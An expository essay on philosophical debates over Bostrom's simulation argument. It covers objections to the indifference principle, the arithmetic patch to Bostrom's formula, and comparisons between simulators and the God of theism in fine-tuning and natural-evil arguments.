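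An obvious repair is to exclude properties like this one, because Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is one of the unsimulated sumans. The third reading does this, but it also excludes the property Bostrom cares about, since Rat knows equally well that if she is simulated, she is a simulated person who stubbed her toe in just that way. Weatherson thinks any purely formal restriction will fail like this, because we can define being unsimulated in terms of being a suman as easily as the reverse. He compares the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. The form of the words "green" and "grue" doesn't show why we should expect future emeralds to be green and not grue.

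On the fourth reading, the principle governs Rat's credences before she takes any evidence about herself into account. Weatherson finds this reasonable and thinks it may be what Bostrom meant. But Rat's present credence that she is simulated will match the share of simulated people only if none of her evidence makes it more or less likely that she is simulated. Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt that this condition holds.

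A person's evidence may include more than her experiences. According to externalists about evidence, such as Timothy Williamson, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from one who hallucinates a dagger, even if neither can tell the difference. For W. V. Quine, our evidence consists of irritations of our sense organs, and a simulated person has no sense organs, or only simulated ones. On either view, simulated and unsimulated people could have the same experiences but different evidence.

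The second reason is logical. Two pieces of evidence can each be irrelevant to a claim on their own but relevant together. If you toss two fair coins, seeing only one result doesn't change the probability that they match, but seeing both shows you whether they do.

Weatherson's third reason is that Bostrom seems to confuse having no reason to think that two things differ in likelihood with having a reason to think they are equally likely. Economists draw a similar line between risk and uncertainty. A gambler who knows that an urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls faces a risk and can set the odds, while one who knows nothing about the contents merely lacks a reason to favour either colour. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) reports that Weatherson later argued that the probabilities of hypotheses about who one is are often imprecise. Anthony Brueckner objected in 2008 that the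 probability that simulated people are in the great majority is inscrutable, and Bostrom replied in 2009 that Brueckner had misconstrued the argument. An inscrutable probability is a bigger problem for someone who says that we are probably simulated than for someone who says only that one of three propositions is true.

### What survives of Weatherson's criticism

In his 2005 reply, Bostrom accepted that the principle governs credences only before a person considers other evidence (Birch 2012, *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*). By his own summary, Bostrom also complained that Weatherson had misread the principle, had no sound argument against the correct reading and had ignored the original paper's arguments for it.

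The suman example does not refute the correct reading. Suppose there are ten million people, nine million of them simulated, and one person in a million in each group has had Rat's experience. Then nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, the suman, have had it. Rat knows that she is one of these ten, so she can have a credence of 0.9 that she is simulated and 0.1 that she is a suman without contradiction. Her evidence bears on whether she is a suman because Weatherson's definition mentions that evidence, but it does not bear on whether she is simulated, provided the experience is equally common in both groups.

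That condition is a factual assumption, and Weatherson is right that ignorance alone cannot support it. But Bostrom can also point out that an ancestor-simulation reproduces the mental history of people like us, including experiences as minor as stubbing a toe. If simulators would prefer interesting lives, a dull life might be evidence of being unsimulated, but Thomas reports that Bostrom called such considerations "at best weak and speculative". Thomas adds that a dull person could belong to a whole simulated world that is run for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants.

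Externalists are harder to answer because they locate the difference in something that Rat cannot detect. In the online appendices to *Reality+*, his book on virtual worlds, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines that a reliable authority tells you half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just unknowingly taken a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking scene. You seem to see a cat, and you have not in fact taken the drug. An externalist could say that the real cat is part of your evidence, so you should be very confident it is there. Chalmers thinks you should be only 50 per cent confident, and most externalists can agree, because they allow that other information may defeat the evidence of the senses. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds the more radical view that you might still know you see a cat, but even she says it would be unreasonable for you to believe it.

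In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2011) published a reply in which Bostrom treated the question as one about betting. Bostrom wrote that people who stuck to such obstinate odds would soon use up their children's college funds. A reader defended the externalists with the example of many people who all claim to be Napoleon. If they all bet on it, all but one will go broke, but an externalist can advise the real Napoleon differently from the others. However, the real Napoleon cannot tell which advice applies to him.

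What remains of Weatherson's criticism is mostly the claim that Rat can be confident she is not simulated without breaking any rule of reasoning. He never said she ought to be confident. Someone who agrees with him has to allow this confidence even when 99.9999 per cent of people are simulated, the case Bostrom used to make the position look unattractive.

In July 2004 the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran an article by Paul Davies that cited Bostrom's paper. In a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), Weatherson remarked that morning papers rarely cite philosophy journals, and regretted that Davies had not mentioned the refutation published in the same journal.

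### Evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom estimates future computing power from the physics and engineering we observe. If we are in a simulation, we may be observing only the physics that the simulators chose to show us, and computers in base-level reality may be much weaker. Anyone who came to believe they were simulated would then lose their reason for believing it. Fabien Besnard raised this objection in a 2004 manuscript. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Chalmers quotes, says the relevant computing power is that of the universe in which the simulation runs, "about which you know essentially nothing".

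In the FAQ, Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is accurate, and the original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

Birch developed the objection most fully. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

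- Science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- Nothing we observe, including our own hands, counts for or against our being simulated.
- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim for his estimates of computing power. He needs the second for the indifference principle, since a person with evidence about their own DNA would not use a sequence's frequency in the population to estimate their chance of having it. He must therefore reject the third, so he trusts physicists about planet-sized computers but doubts that he has hands. Birch calls this a "curious form of selective scepticism".

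On his website, Bostrom treats Birch's objection as similar to the one he answers in the FAQ. But Birch had considered that answer and found it too weak. In the first case, he says, it follows only that we are simulated, not that almost everybody like us is, because the true limits on computers might be so tight that simulating one person takes a machine the size of a galaxy. So the two cases yield four possibilities, the original three and the possibility that we are simulated whatever the share of simulated people. This fourth possibility falls under Bostrom's third proposition as worded in the FAQ, which is about us, but not as worded in the 2003 formula, which is about the fraction of all people who are simulated.

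The longer list supports only the conditional claim that if the first two propositions are false and we are not simulated, then most people like us are simulated. Birch doubts that any particular credence follows. He asks us to suppose that only people without the DNA sequence are reliably told the true share of carriers, and that you are told 60 per cent. Unless you already have reason to think you lack the sequence, you have no reason to trust the figure. If you do have such a reason, it is also evidence, and you should not go by the figure alone.

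Part of this objection fails on Birch's own terms. You have learned that if you lack the sequence, 60 per cent of people have it. This is true if 60 per cent do have it, or if some other share have it and you are a carrier. In the first case, your credence that you have the sequence should be 0.6, by the ordinary principle, which Birch finds reasonable. In the second, it should be 1. Your overall credence should be a weighted average of the two, so it should be at least 0.6.

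But this calculation doesn't account for an accurate report being a clue. People without the sequence always hear the truth, while carriers may hear anything, so a person whose figure is correct is more likely to lack the sequence. Similarly, if simulators often show people false physics, having accurate evidence about computers would be a sign of not being simulated. How much this matters depends on the numbers. If there were a million simulated histories for every original one, and only one simulation in a thousand showed its inhabitants the true limits of computation, the simulated would still outnumber the unsimulated by 1,000 to one among people with accurate evidence.

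Birch sees no reason why simulators would refrain from misleading their creations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly asks what entitles us to any prior views about the aims of whoever might run a simulation. This is a fair point about simulators in general. But in Bostrom's second case we suppose that we are not simulated, so the simulators in question are our own descendants or civilizations like ours. We know something about them, and if they run faithful ancestor-simulations, the inhabitants will see the physics we see.

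Chalmers answers Tegmark differently, saying that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. Birch had already explained why this is not enough for Bostrom's argument. Nobody has seen a planet-sized computer, only evidence that one is possible, and simulators could fake that evidence by simulating the experiences of a single observer. A simulated person could be sure only that at least one civilization can run at least one simulation.

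Birch allows that selective scepticism would be reasonable in one situation, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. If I knew that I had an exact duplicate, with all the same experiences, I could not tell which of the two I was, but both of us would have the same good reasons for our beliefs about physics. Simulated people, however, will generally not be exact duplicates of anyone, and wherever their experiences differ from those of an unsimulated person, they may be deceived.

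Thomas accepts that it is hard to imagine evidence for a large majority of simulated people that does not already assume one is not simulated. His remedy is to make the assumption openly. Supposing that I am not simulated, my ordinary evidence does describe base-level reality, and I can use it to estimate how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated one. He counts only people who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth. He then proves that

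odds that I am simulated ≥ expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person, supposing that I am not simulated

The proof needs only a form of the indifference principle. In worlds with r simulated people for each unsimulated one, I am r times as likely to be simulated as not. Summing over the possible values of r gives the result. The odds may be higher than the expected value of r because in some worlds all people of this kind may be simulated.

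Suppose that, if we are not simulated, there is a 1 per cent chance of a million simulated people for each of us and a 99 per cent chance of none. The expected number is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 10,000 to one. Someone who shares Bostrom's original credence of one third, which is odds of one to two, must hold that if we are not simulated, the chance of such a future is at most one in two million. Thomas does not assume that our physics would be accurate if we were simulated, so the self-undermining objection does not apply to his version. His version depends heavily on the forecast, since even a small probability of an enormous number of simulations can give a large expected number.

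Besnard and Birch weaken Bostrom's claim that his argument is unlike scepticism. Chalmers accepts that one can easily turn the simulation argument into an argument for doubting some scientific knowledge, though he denies that it leads to doubt about the external world as a whole. Someone who becomes confident of being simulated can no longer take Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations a second as a fact about base-level reality.

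### The objection that we are early

A more popular objection is that nobody has yet built an ancestor-simulation, so we must be living before simulated people exist. The podcast host Joe Rogan pressed it on Bostrom for much of the second half of a 2019 interview, and Bostrom calls it Rogan's "notorious" fourth option. Bostrom replies that simulated people would have the same impression, because nobody can tell from their own experience which generation they belong to.

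Bostrom sketches a parallel argument about planets that an advanced civilization has made habitable and seeded with life. Being early would matter in that argument, because people on such planets could work out the age of the universe, as we can, and might conclude that few earlier civilizations had had time to engineer planets. A simulated person who measured the age of the universe, however, would learn only the age that the simulators gave it.

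The objection is harder to answer when it concerns simulations that we create ourselves. Suppose I have just made a trillion simulated people. Chalmers discusses the objection that I know I am not one of them, because I cannot have created myself. Bostrom thinks that if each of them has exactly my experiences, including the experience of making a trillion people, I should be much more confident that I am one of them than that I am their maker. Many philosophers disagree. If instead their experiences differ from mine, and none of them remembers making anybody, I can tell that I am not among them.

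Chalmers avoids the dispute by not counting anyone we create, directly or through the people we create. The argument then concerns only simulated people made by others. Someone who thinks we are early should therefore say that we are the only unsimulated civilization with people like us, so nobody else could have made us. Bostrom's first two propositions require nearly all civilizations to die out or refrain from running simulations. If there is only one civilization, only that one has to do so, which Chalmers finds more plausible.

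The objection also affects what we should conclude if our descendants build such simulations. In 2003 Bostrom said that if we ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated too. Thomas rejects the common view that finding many simulations in our world must raise the odds that we are in one. Finding that simulated people far outnumbered everybody else here would be straightforward evidence of their share of all people only if our world were base-level reality.

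### The error in the formula

All these critics accepted Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported an error in it that had gone unnoticed for eight years. The 2003 formula used the same average population for simulated and original histories, so population cancelled out. But ancestor-simulations reproduce only the histories of the civilizations that run them, and these may have had far fewer people than civilizations that run none.

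Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations. One of them has a history of 10¹¹ people and simulates it 1,000 times. The other 999 run no simulations and have 10¹⁵ people each. On average each civilization runs one simulation, so there is one simulated history for each original one, and the formula gives 0.5. Counting people gives

simulated: 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁴

unsimulated: 999 × 10¹⁵ + 10¹¹ ≈ 10¹⁸

true fraction: 10¹⁴ / (10¹⁴ + 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.0001

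The formula is wrong by a factor of about 5,000.

In this example only one civilization in a thousand runs simulations, so a defender could say that one of the first two propositions is roughly true anyway. Bostrom and Kulczycki describe a case that is worse for the argument, with one huge civilization that never becomes posthuman and many small ones that do. Suppose the huge one has 10¹⁸ people, and 99 others have 10¹¹ people each and simulate their own histories 1,000 times. Then 99 per cent of civilizations become posthuman and all of those run simulations, but about 99 per cent of people are unsimulated, so all three propositions are false.

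Their first patch adds the assumption that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have, on average, astronomically more people before the posthuman stage than those that do. They use one million times as many as an example of the limit. The patch also relies on the earlier estimate that a posthuman civilization could run an astronomical number of simulations. The first example above stays within the population limit, since 10¹⁵ is only 10,000 times 10¹¹, but the argument fails there because 1,000 simulations are too few. If the one civilization ran a trillion, there would be 10²³ simulated people and the true fraction would be about 0.99999. At Bostrom's published figure of one second per simulation, a million of his planet-sized computers, each using a millionth of its power, could run a trillion in about twelve days. At the corrected figure of up to fifteen seconds, it would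 take them at most about half a year.

The proof starts from the assumption that each civilization that runs simulations runs at least a trillion, and that its history has h people on average. Each one therefore produces at least 10¹² × h simulated people. For unsimulated people to make up even 1 per cent of the total, there must be about 10¹⁰ × h unsimulated people for each simulating civilization. A civilization that runs no simulations supplies at most 10⁶ × h, so there must be about 10,000 such civilizations for each one that simulates. If a hundred or more of those 10,000 became posthuman, then almost no posthuman civilization runs many simulations, which is the second proposition. If fewer than a hundred did, almost no civilization becomes posthuman, which is the first.

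To show that the population assumption is plausible, Bostrom and Kulczycki suppose that a civilization that runs simulations has 100 billion people, roughly the number who have lived so far. Civilizations that don't simulate would each need more than 10¹⁷ people to violate the assumption. A steady population of 20 billion would take five million generations, or about 100 million years, to reach that number. By then, they say, a species like ours should have died out or matured.

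This is convincing for a species that stays on one planet, but less so for one that spreads to millions of planets without building posthuman computers, though it is hard to see how a species could spread that far without building them. Because the assumption concerns an average, a few civilizations of that size could make it false. If one civilization in a thousand had 10²¹ people, the average would be at least 10¹⁸. Bostrom and Kulczycki could answer that the limit of a million is much stricter than they need.

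Their second patch does not depend on population, because it uses what we know about our place in history. They rank people by how close their births were to the invention of the first processor that ran at one megahertz. Suppose your rank is one billion. Every history that includes this invention and enough births contains exactly one person of that rank, however large its total population, so you can compare numbers of histories instead of numbers of people. In the first example there are 1,000 simulated histories and 1,000 original ones. If all of them include the invention, half the people with your rank are simulated, and the formula's answer of 0.5 is right after all.

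The patch fails if we know something else about ourselves that indicates we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine we had reason to think simulating civilizations always start within a year of that first processor and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants take much longer. Since we have gone decades without simulating anybody, we would have evidence that we are not simulated. They know of no reason to think civilizations behave this way. They add that the doomsday argument could supply a third patch, because it counts against histories with vastly more people than have lived so far, but they prefer not to rely on it.

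Chalmers points out that the formula also overlooks unsimulated people with experiences like ours who might live after the posthuman stage begins, for example as robots, or on planets where posthumans restage human history with living bodies. He thinks it reasonable to expect simulated people to outnumber them, because of the physical resources involved, but this is a further assumption. He also finds a slip in the logic of Bostrom's wording of the third proposition as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". Most people could be simulated without our knowing it, and then we need not be confident that we are simulated. According to Chalmers, Bostrom can say only that we should be confident that either something keeps simulated people from being the majority or we are simulated.

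Wehr (2017) tried to formalise both patched arguments in predicate logic and found errors in each. He corrected them and proved the best versions he could, but judged the results much less impressive than they had first appeared, partly because of vague words for quantities. In the 2011 proof, for example, the claim that "almost no" civilizations do something counts as true if about one in a hundred does.

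## Simulators compared with the God of theism

The objections in the last section leave open what kind of being a simulator would be. Near the end of *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom says that simulators would in some ways be like gods to the people they simulate. They would have created the world we see, and they would be more intelligent than we are. They would be "omnipotent" in the sense that they could interfere with our world even in ways that break its physical laws, and "omniscient" in the sense that they could monitor everything that happens in it. The quotation marks are Bostrom's. He calls the analogy with religion loose, because all the beings and processes involved can be naturalistic, meaning subject to the laws of nature at whatever level of reality they exist.

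Simulators may have simulators of their own. Bostrom calls them demigods, because more powerful gods at deeper levels can punish all of them except those in base-level reality. He imagines someone developing this idea into a "naturalistic theogony", an account of the gods and their descent that would study how the prospect of reward or punishment affects the inhabitants of each level. If nobody can be sure of living in base-level reality, everybody has to allow that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds and perhaps in an afterlife. Even people in base-level reality would have a selfish reason to behave well, because they could not know they were there, and this would strengthen everybody else's reason to do so.

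All this depends on the simulators caring about what we call good conduct. A simulator who rewarded amusing behaviour would give people a reason to be amusing. In the FAQ, Bostrom notes that simulators might be descended from humans who recognised familiar norms, but he thinks this adds only "a little bit of credibility" to the idea that they are moral.

Bostrom is also more explicit about God there than he was in 2003. The simulation hypothesis leaves open whether an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good deity exists. Simulators might have evolved in a godless universe, or an infinite God might have created them and everything else. Theists can therefore accept the hypothesis, but only if they give up the belief that God made this world directly.

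### Six attributes

A simulator could have complete power over us, since whoever runs the program can change its laws, edit our memories or restart it from an earlier state. But theists usually hold that God can do anything logically possible, whereas simulators can do only what their computers and the laws of their own world allow. Because their computing power would be limited, Bostrom suspects that they might end a simulation that used too much of it.

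The simulators' knowledge would also be limited. They could read every mind in the simulation and still not know what was going to happen. Dainton points out in *Natural evil* (2020) that a world-maker who is not all-knowing may have to build a planet and watch it to find out how it will develop. The God of theism, being all-knowing, would know this without creating the planet.

The simulation argument includes no claim about the simulators' goodness. They need only the desire and ability to run simulations, which a bored or cruel civilization could have. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, writes that if we are simulated, we exist at the whim of powerful entities "whose kindness we have little reason to expect". All the badness of the world would then seem to reflect their cruelty or callous disregard.

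The philosopher Christophe Facal argues that the evil in the world makes it less likely that we are simulated. Since humans have extended moral concern to more and more beings, he expects simulators to regard simulated people as moral subjects too. He is extrapolating from one species to beings we know nothing about. Even if he is right about most simulators, suffering is weaker evidence against simulation than against God, since a decent civilization may have some callous members.

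Everett calls simulators "effectively eternal" in relation to us. They could pause our world for a century of their own time and nobody in it would notice. In their own world, though, they may be as mortal as we are, so a simulator could die and leave the program running, like one of the deities on Philo's list. Theism allows only one God, whereas a simulation might be the work of a whole civilization, a research team or, as Everett suggests, a single dissident with a powerful computer in the basement. Different simulated worlds could have different makers.

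The remaining difference is origin. In the usual theistic view, God has no cause and could not have failed to exist. Simulators have a history, because they evolved, were built, or are simulated themselves. This may make them easier for a secular reader to believe in, but it also weakens any explanation that appeals to them, because it leaves their own world unexplained.

### Everett's Humean creationism

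Everett calls the view that intelligent but imperfect beings made our world "Humean creationism", and he thinks it is almost certainly true. He argues that virtual worlds with conscious inhabitants are physically possible, that people will very probably build them, and that they will build a great many. He concludes that people living then ought to believe they are probably in one of these worlds, and that we ought to believe the same, since it makes no difference whether anyone has built the worlds yet.

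Everett supports the claim about timing with a variation on his vat room. This time the device on the attendant's head records her experiences and sends them to the 99 brains ten minutes later. She knows she is not one of the brains as they are now, because they are having the experiences she had ten minutes ago. But in ten minutes 99 brains will be having exactly the experience she is having now, so she cannot tell whether she is the attendant now or one of the brains then. Everett then replaces the ten minutes with a thousand years and the recording with a computer. If *m* worlds containing experiences like ours will ever exist, and one of them is real, he puts the probability that ours is artificial at (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is 0.999 for a thousand worlds.

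The recorded experiences are exact copies, but simulated people of the future would only resemble us, so Everett relies on something like the bland indifference principle. He is also much more confident than Bostrom, because he thinks our descendants will very likely build the worlds. He answers one possible obstacle, a moral ban, by observing that such bans are never perfectly obeyed and that one offender would be enough, but he says much less about extinction.

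Everett's makers are ordinary beings with extraordinary power over one world. He says that we are "almost fictional" to them and that the worst we can do to them is disappoint them. Novelists have similar power over their characters, and we don't consider them divine for it. Everett's argument could establish that we have makers, but they would still be as fallible as he describes.

### Steinhart's endless series

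Everett is mainly concerned with the makers of our own world, while Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, asks who made those makers. He works out what the simulation argument would mean for theology, without judging whether it succeeds. The philosopher David Pearce had called the argument perhaps the first interesting one for a creator in 2,000 years, which Steinhart considers an overreaction.

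Steinhart starts from Bostrom's remark that simulations can run inside simulations, and asks how many levels there are. Any finite number seems arbitrary to him, and any reason to think our universe is simulated seems to apply equally to the universe simulating it. He concludes that the series never ends. Each deeper universe has more powerful computers and more intelligent inhabitants than the one it simulates. It also lasts longer, since starting a simulation takes at least one step of computation and stopping it takes another.

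Bostrom's argument could show that almost all people like us are simulated, but there could still be one unsimulated world underneath all the simulated ones. Bostrom leaves open whether the hierarchy of simulations has to end somewhere.

Steinhart uses the endless series to revise the cosmological argument, which infers God from the existence of the world. In a familiar version, Thomas Aquinas argues that every event has a cause, that the chain of causes cannot go back for ever, and that there must therefore be a first cause, God. Critics reply that an endless chain is possible. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted this for the sake of argument. He imagined a geometry book that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. The earlier copy explains the present one, but no copy explains why there have been any such books at all.

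Steinhart replaces the books with computers. A deeper computer accounts for each computer in the series, but none of them explains why there are any. He argues that the best explanation is an infinite computer outside the series, which he identifies with God. It would be at least as powerful as an accelerating Turing machine, an idealised computer that takes half as long over each step as over the last. If the first step takes one second, the machine completes infinitely many steps in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 seconds. Every computer in the series is both hardware that runs a universe and software that runs on a deeper computer, whereas God is only hardware.

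In his similar design argument, a deeper civilization designed our universe, a still deeper and more intelligent one designed theirs, and so on, with God as the undesigned designer at the limit of the sequence.

Both arguments infer the nature of the limit from the members of the series, which is risky. The numbers 1, 2, 3, ... are all finite, for example, but their limit is infinite. Steinhart himself says that God differs from the computers in the series because each of them runs on another and God does not. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that God is intelligent like the civilizations, and he offers only extrapolation. At the end of the paper he admits that he remains suspicious of infinite regresses.

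Steinhart also finds that this God has little in common with the creator of Christian tradition. The picture seems to him closer to Neoplatonism, the school of the third-century philosopher Plotinus, in which all reality flows from a single source, the One, through descending levels that each produce the next. In Steinhart's series, endless levels of simulators come between God and our world. He describes God as maximally early, creative, powerful and intelligent, but does not include goodness.

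Steinhart gives a similar account of the afterlife. The computer that runs our universe might keep a record of each life, and our simulators could use it to re-create a dead person in their own world. Their simulators could do the same, so the person would move closer to God with each death. Steinhart compares this to the philosopher John Hick's theory that people live through a series of lives in different worlds on the way to perfection. But if the levels are endless, a person will always have infinitely many left to rise through.

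### Fine-tuning

Steinhart's God depends on the series of simulators. Theists more often infer God from our own universe, and many of them now rely on fine-tuning. The laws of physics contain constants, such as the strength of gravity and the mass of the proton, that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. The philosopher Robin Collins, whom Crummett (2020) quotes in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, argues that if gravity had been very slightly weaker, the universe would have flown apart before galaxies and stars could form, and if it had been very slightly stronger, the universe would have collapsed before life could evolve. Proponents say it would be extremely improbable for the constants to fall within the narrow range that permits life if there were no designer, but not very improbable if God exists and wants there to be life. They conclude that finding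 the constants within that range should raise our credence in God.

In *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Mizrahi objects that the evidence supports a designer, and simulators are designers too. They could have programmed our universe for life without being supernatural.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the effect on the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that before considering fine-tuning a person gives a probability of 0.90 to there being no designer, 0.09 to simulators having made our universe without any God, and 0.01 to God having made it directly. Suppose also that the chance of life-friendly constants is one in a million without a designer and one in ten with either kind.

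| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of life-friendly constants | Prior × chance | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.00009 |
| Simulators | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| God | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.0100009. Fine-tuning almost eliminates the hypothesis that there is no designer and raises the credence in God from 0.01 to 0.10. But simulators are still nine times as probable as God, because the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses.

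A theist could dispute that last assumption. If a good God was certain to choose constants that permit life, while simulators had only one chance in ten of doing so, God would be slightly more probable, at about 0.53. Simulators who wanted to replay their own past, however, would copy their own constants, which would make ours very likely. But then their universe already had life-friendly constants, which would still need explaining. Simulators help explain fine-tuning only if they chose our constants instead of copying them from their own universe.

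Apart from this, the result depends on the prior ratio of 9 to 1. Mizrahi gives reasons for favouring simulators. He says they differ from us only in degree, so the hypothesis is simpler and fits better with what we know. He also thinks it leaves fewer questions open, since believers in a supernatural designer must explain where the designer came from, why there is only one and why it wanted life. This is less convincing, because believers in simulators face much the same questions. He adds that the simulation hypothesis is testable, for example by looking for an upper limit to the energy of cosmic rays. But physicists predicted such a limit in the 1960s without assuming that the universe is simulated.

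Other objections to the fine-tuning argument count equally against a simulator and God. If there are a hundred million universes with different constants, and one in a million permits life, we should expect about a hundred to permit life without any designer. Some philosophers reply that this explains why some universe permits life but not why ours does. Others answer that the same complaint would count against any explanation of how life began on this planet. Jonathan Weisberg, whom Mizrahi also discusses, points out that we have long known that our universe permits life. The new discovery is that life requires a narrow range of constants, which he thinks is no more likely with a designer than without one.

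### The simulators' own universe

Simulators also need a universe that permits life. Anyone who gives them a prior of 0.09 before learning about fine-tuning is presumably taking such a universe for granted. If its constants had only one chance in a million of being right, the simulators' product in the table has to be multiplied by another millionth:

0.09 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.000000009

The credence in God is then about 0.999, and the credence in simulators is about 0.00001. An atheist can avoid this result by supposing that the laws of base-level reality differ from ours and let life arise easily, but nobody has evidence of such laws.

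Nikk Effingham of the University of Birmingham accepts the objection and tries to avoid it. In a talk at the University of York, *Simulations all the way up* (2023), he said that merely being in a simulation does not remove the problem of fine-tuning, because the same reasoning applies to the unsimulated universe at the top. (Effingham counts upwards from our world, where Steinhart counts downwards.) But if the chain of simulations were infinite, there would be no top universe, and every universe would have life-friendly constants because someone in the next one up had chosen them. In the paper that followed, *Simulations all the way up! An atheist's response to the Fine-tuning Argument* (2026, forthcoming in *Analytic Philosophy*), Effingham argues that fine-tuning, together with a simulation argument that has a very weak conclusion, should lead atheists to believe that we live in a simulation.

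Effingham's advice is meant for atheists, and the invented figures show why. Suppose someone gives the infinite chain a prior of 0.001, taken from the 0.90 for no designer, and the usual one-in-ten chance of producing our constants. Multiplying these gives 0.0001, over a hundred times the product for no designer. But God's product is 0.001, so God ends up with a probability of about 0.91 and the chain with about 0.09. If the person's prior for God were only one in a million, the chain would end up with about 0.99. Effingham's argument can therefore move a firm atheist towards simulation, but it has little force for someone who already considers God more probable than the infinite chain.

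The theist can also ask Leibniz's question about the chain as a whole. Each universe has a maker, but nothing explains why there are any universes or makers at all, and theists hold that only a being that could not have failed to exist can end the search for explanations. Dainton accepts that someone who finds this persuasive has no reason to change their mind on learning that we are simulated, because God would still be the creator of base-level reality.

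Atheists can answer that explanation may have to stop somewhere and might as well stop at the universe, as Philo suggests in Hume's *Dialogues*. Theists don't stop there because universes and civilizations seem like they might not have existed, whereas God is supposed to exist necessarily. This is a real difference between God and simulators. But fine-tuning is no evidence that a necessary being is possible, so the theist also needs the cosmological argument.

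### Natural evil and the simulators

Simulators can also help theists explain why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow earthquakes and childhood cancers. Theists often explain murder and torture by appealing to human free will, but no human chose cancer. Some have therefore blamed natural evils such as cancer on other free creatures. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) calls such explanations "subsumption theodicies", a theodicy being an attempt to reconcile God with evil. One traditional version blames the Fall, the first humans' disobedience to God, and another blames demons. A more recent version holds simulators responsible.

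Dainton mentioned this idea in 2002. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, turned it into an argument that many theists are committed to believing that we are simulated, which he regards as an embarrassment for them. His 2012 blog post, *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part IV*, uses an analogy. If you knew that Caleb was incapable of a heinous act, and the evidence indicated that he had murdered an infant, you would conclude that somebody else did it, not that the murder was acceptable. Johnson argues that theists who claim to know that God is perfectly good should likewise conclude that somebody else designed a world with natural disasters built into its laws.

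Johnson thinks the most likely culprit behind natural evil is a computer programmer. His support for this in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I* (2012) is weak. He credits Bostrom with a 20 per cent chance that we are simulated, and reaches the figure by listing five possibilities, such as extinction and loss of interest, and treating them as equally likely. Bostrom's indifference principle does not support this step because it does not cover rival hypotheses about the world. As one of Johnson's readers pointed out, anyone can change the answer by dividing the possibilities differently. Johnson replied that his five possibilities cover every case, and that someone who knows nothing about which is more likely should treat them as equally likely. But in the post itself he puts little weight on the exact number, because his argument requires only that simulators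 are more plausible than alternatives such as an evil demon.

Another reader objected that the benefits of nature may be inseparable from its disasters. Johnson answered that most theists believe in heaven, so they cannot say that a world without disasters is impossible. The reader replied that heaven rewards moral choices already made and that the natural world is where people make them. This reply is reasonable for theists who think dangers help form character, but it does not obviously account for the suffering of animals or infants.

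Dainton treats simulators as a serious solution. He answers the objection that computers may be incapable of consciousness by describing other ways to make an artificial world. Advanced technology might feed false experiences to biological brains, or build a physical environment like the giant film set in *The Truman Show*, perhaps in miniature. These alternatives protect his solution from doubts about conscious machines, but Bostrom's calculation does not directly support them because it concerns people whose minds run on computers.

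If our world is simulated, a believer's evidence for God might be part of the simulation. Dainton replies that arguments from pure reason or from morality would be unaffected, and that God could still reveal himself to simulated people. He adds that scripture could be largely true if our history resembled that of base-level reality, except for passages involving natural evils, which would have no counterpart there. For a Christian this is a large exception, since it seems to include the plagues of Egypt and the healing of the sick.

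The idea has an ancient precedent in the teaching of Basilides, a second-century Gnostic. As Dainton describes it, lesser deities emanated from the true God and created a heaven, others emanated from them and created another, and so on through 365 levels. Our world was the lowest, which explained its faults. Other Christians condemned this teaching as heresy.

Dainton also points out that a convinced theist has a reason to believe in simulation that does not depend on forecasts about computers. Some invented figures show how strong it could be. Suppose a theist thinks that, if God exists, there is a 5 per cent chance that our world is simulated. Suppose the chance of natural evils like ours is 0.001 if God made the world directly and 0.5 if simulators made it. Given the evils we see, the theist's credence in simulation should rise to

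(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96

The solution achieves less for someone undecided about God. It raises the chance of such evils if God exists from 0.001 to about 0.026. If their chance without God is 0.5, natural evil now favours atheism by about 19 to 1, down from 500 to 1. How much simulators help theism therefore depends on how probable simulators were to begin with.

Crummett compares simulators with demons and the Fall. Dainton had rejected demons because science explains earthquakes without them. Crummett answers that demons need not cause each earthquake, since they might have altered the laws of nature long ago. He objects instead that a struggle between angels and demons would be unlikely to leave laws so precisely suited to life. He imagines two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials of a hundred settings each, where only about five of the 10²⁴ combinations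 pick up a station. They would be very unlikely to end up on a station that neither of them wanted. Simulators avoid this problem because they could have aimed at the world we see, and they might be indifferent rather than kind or malicious.

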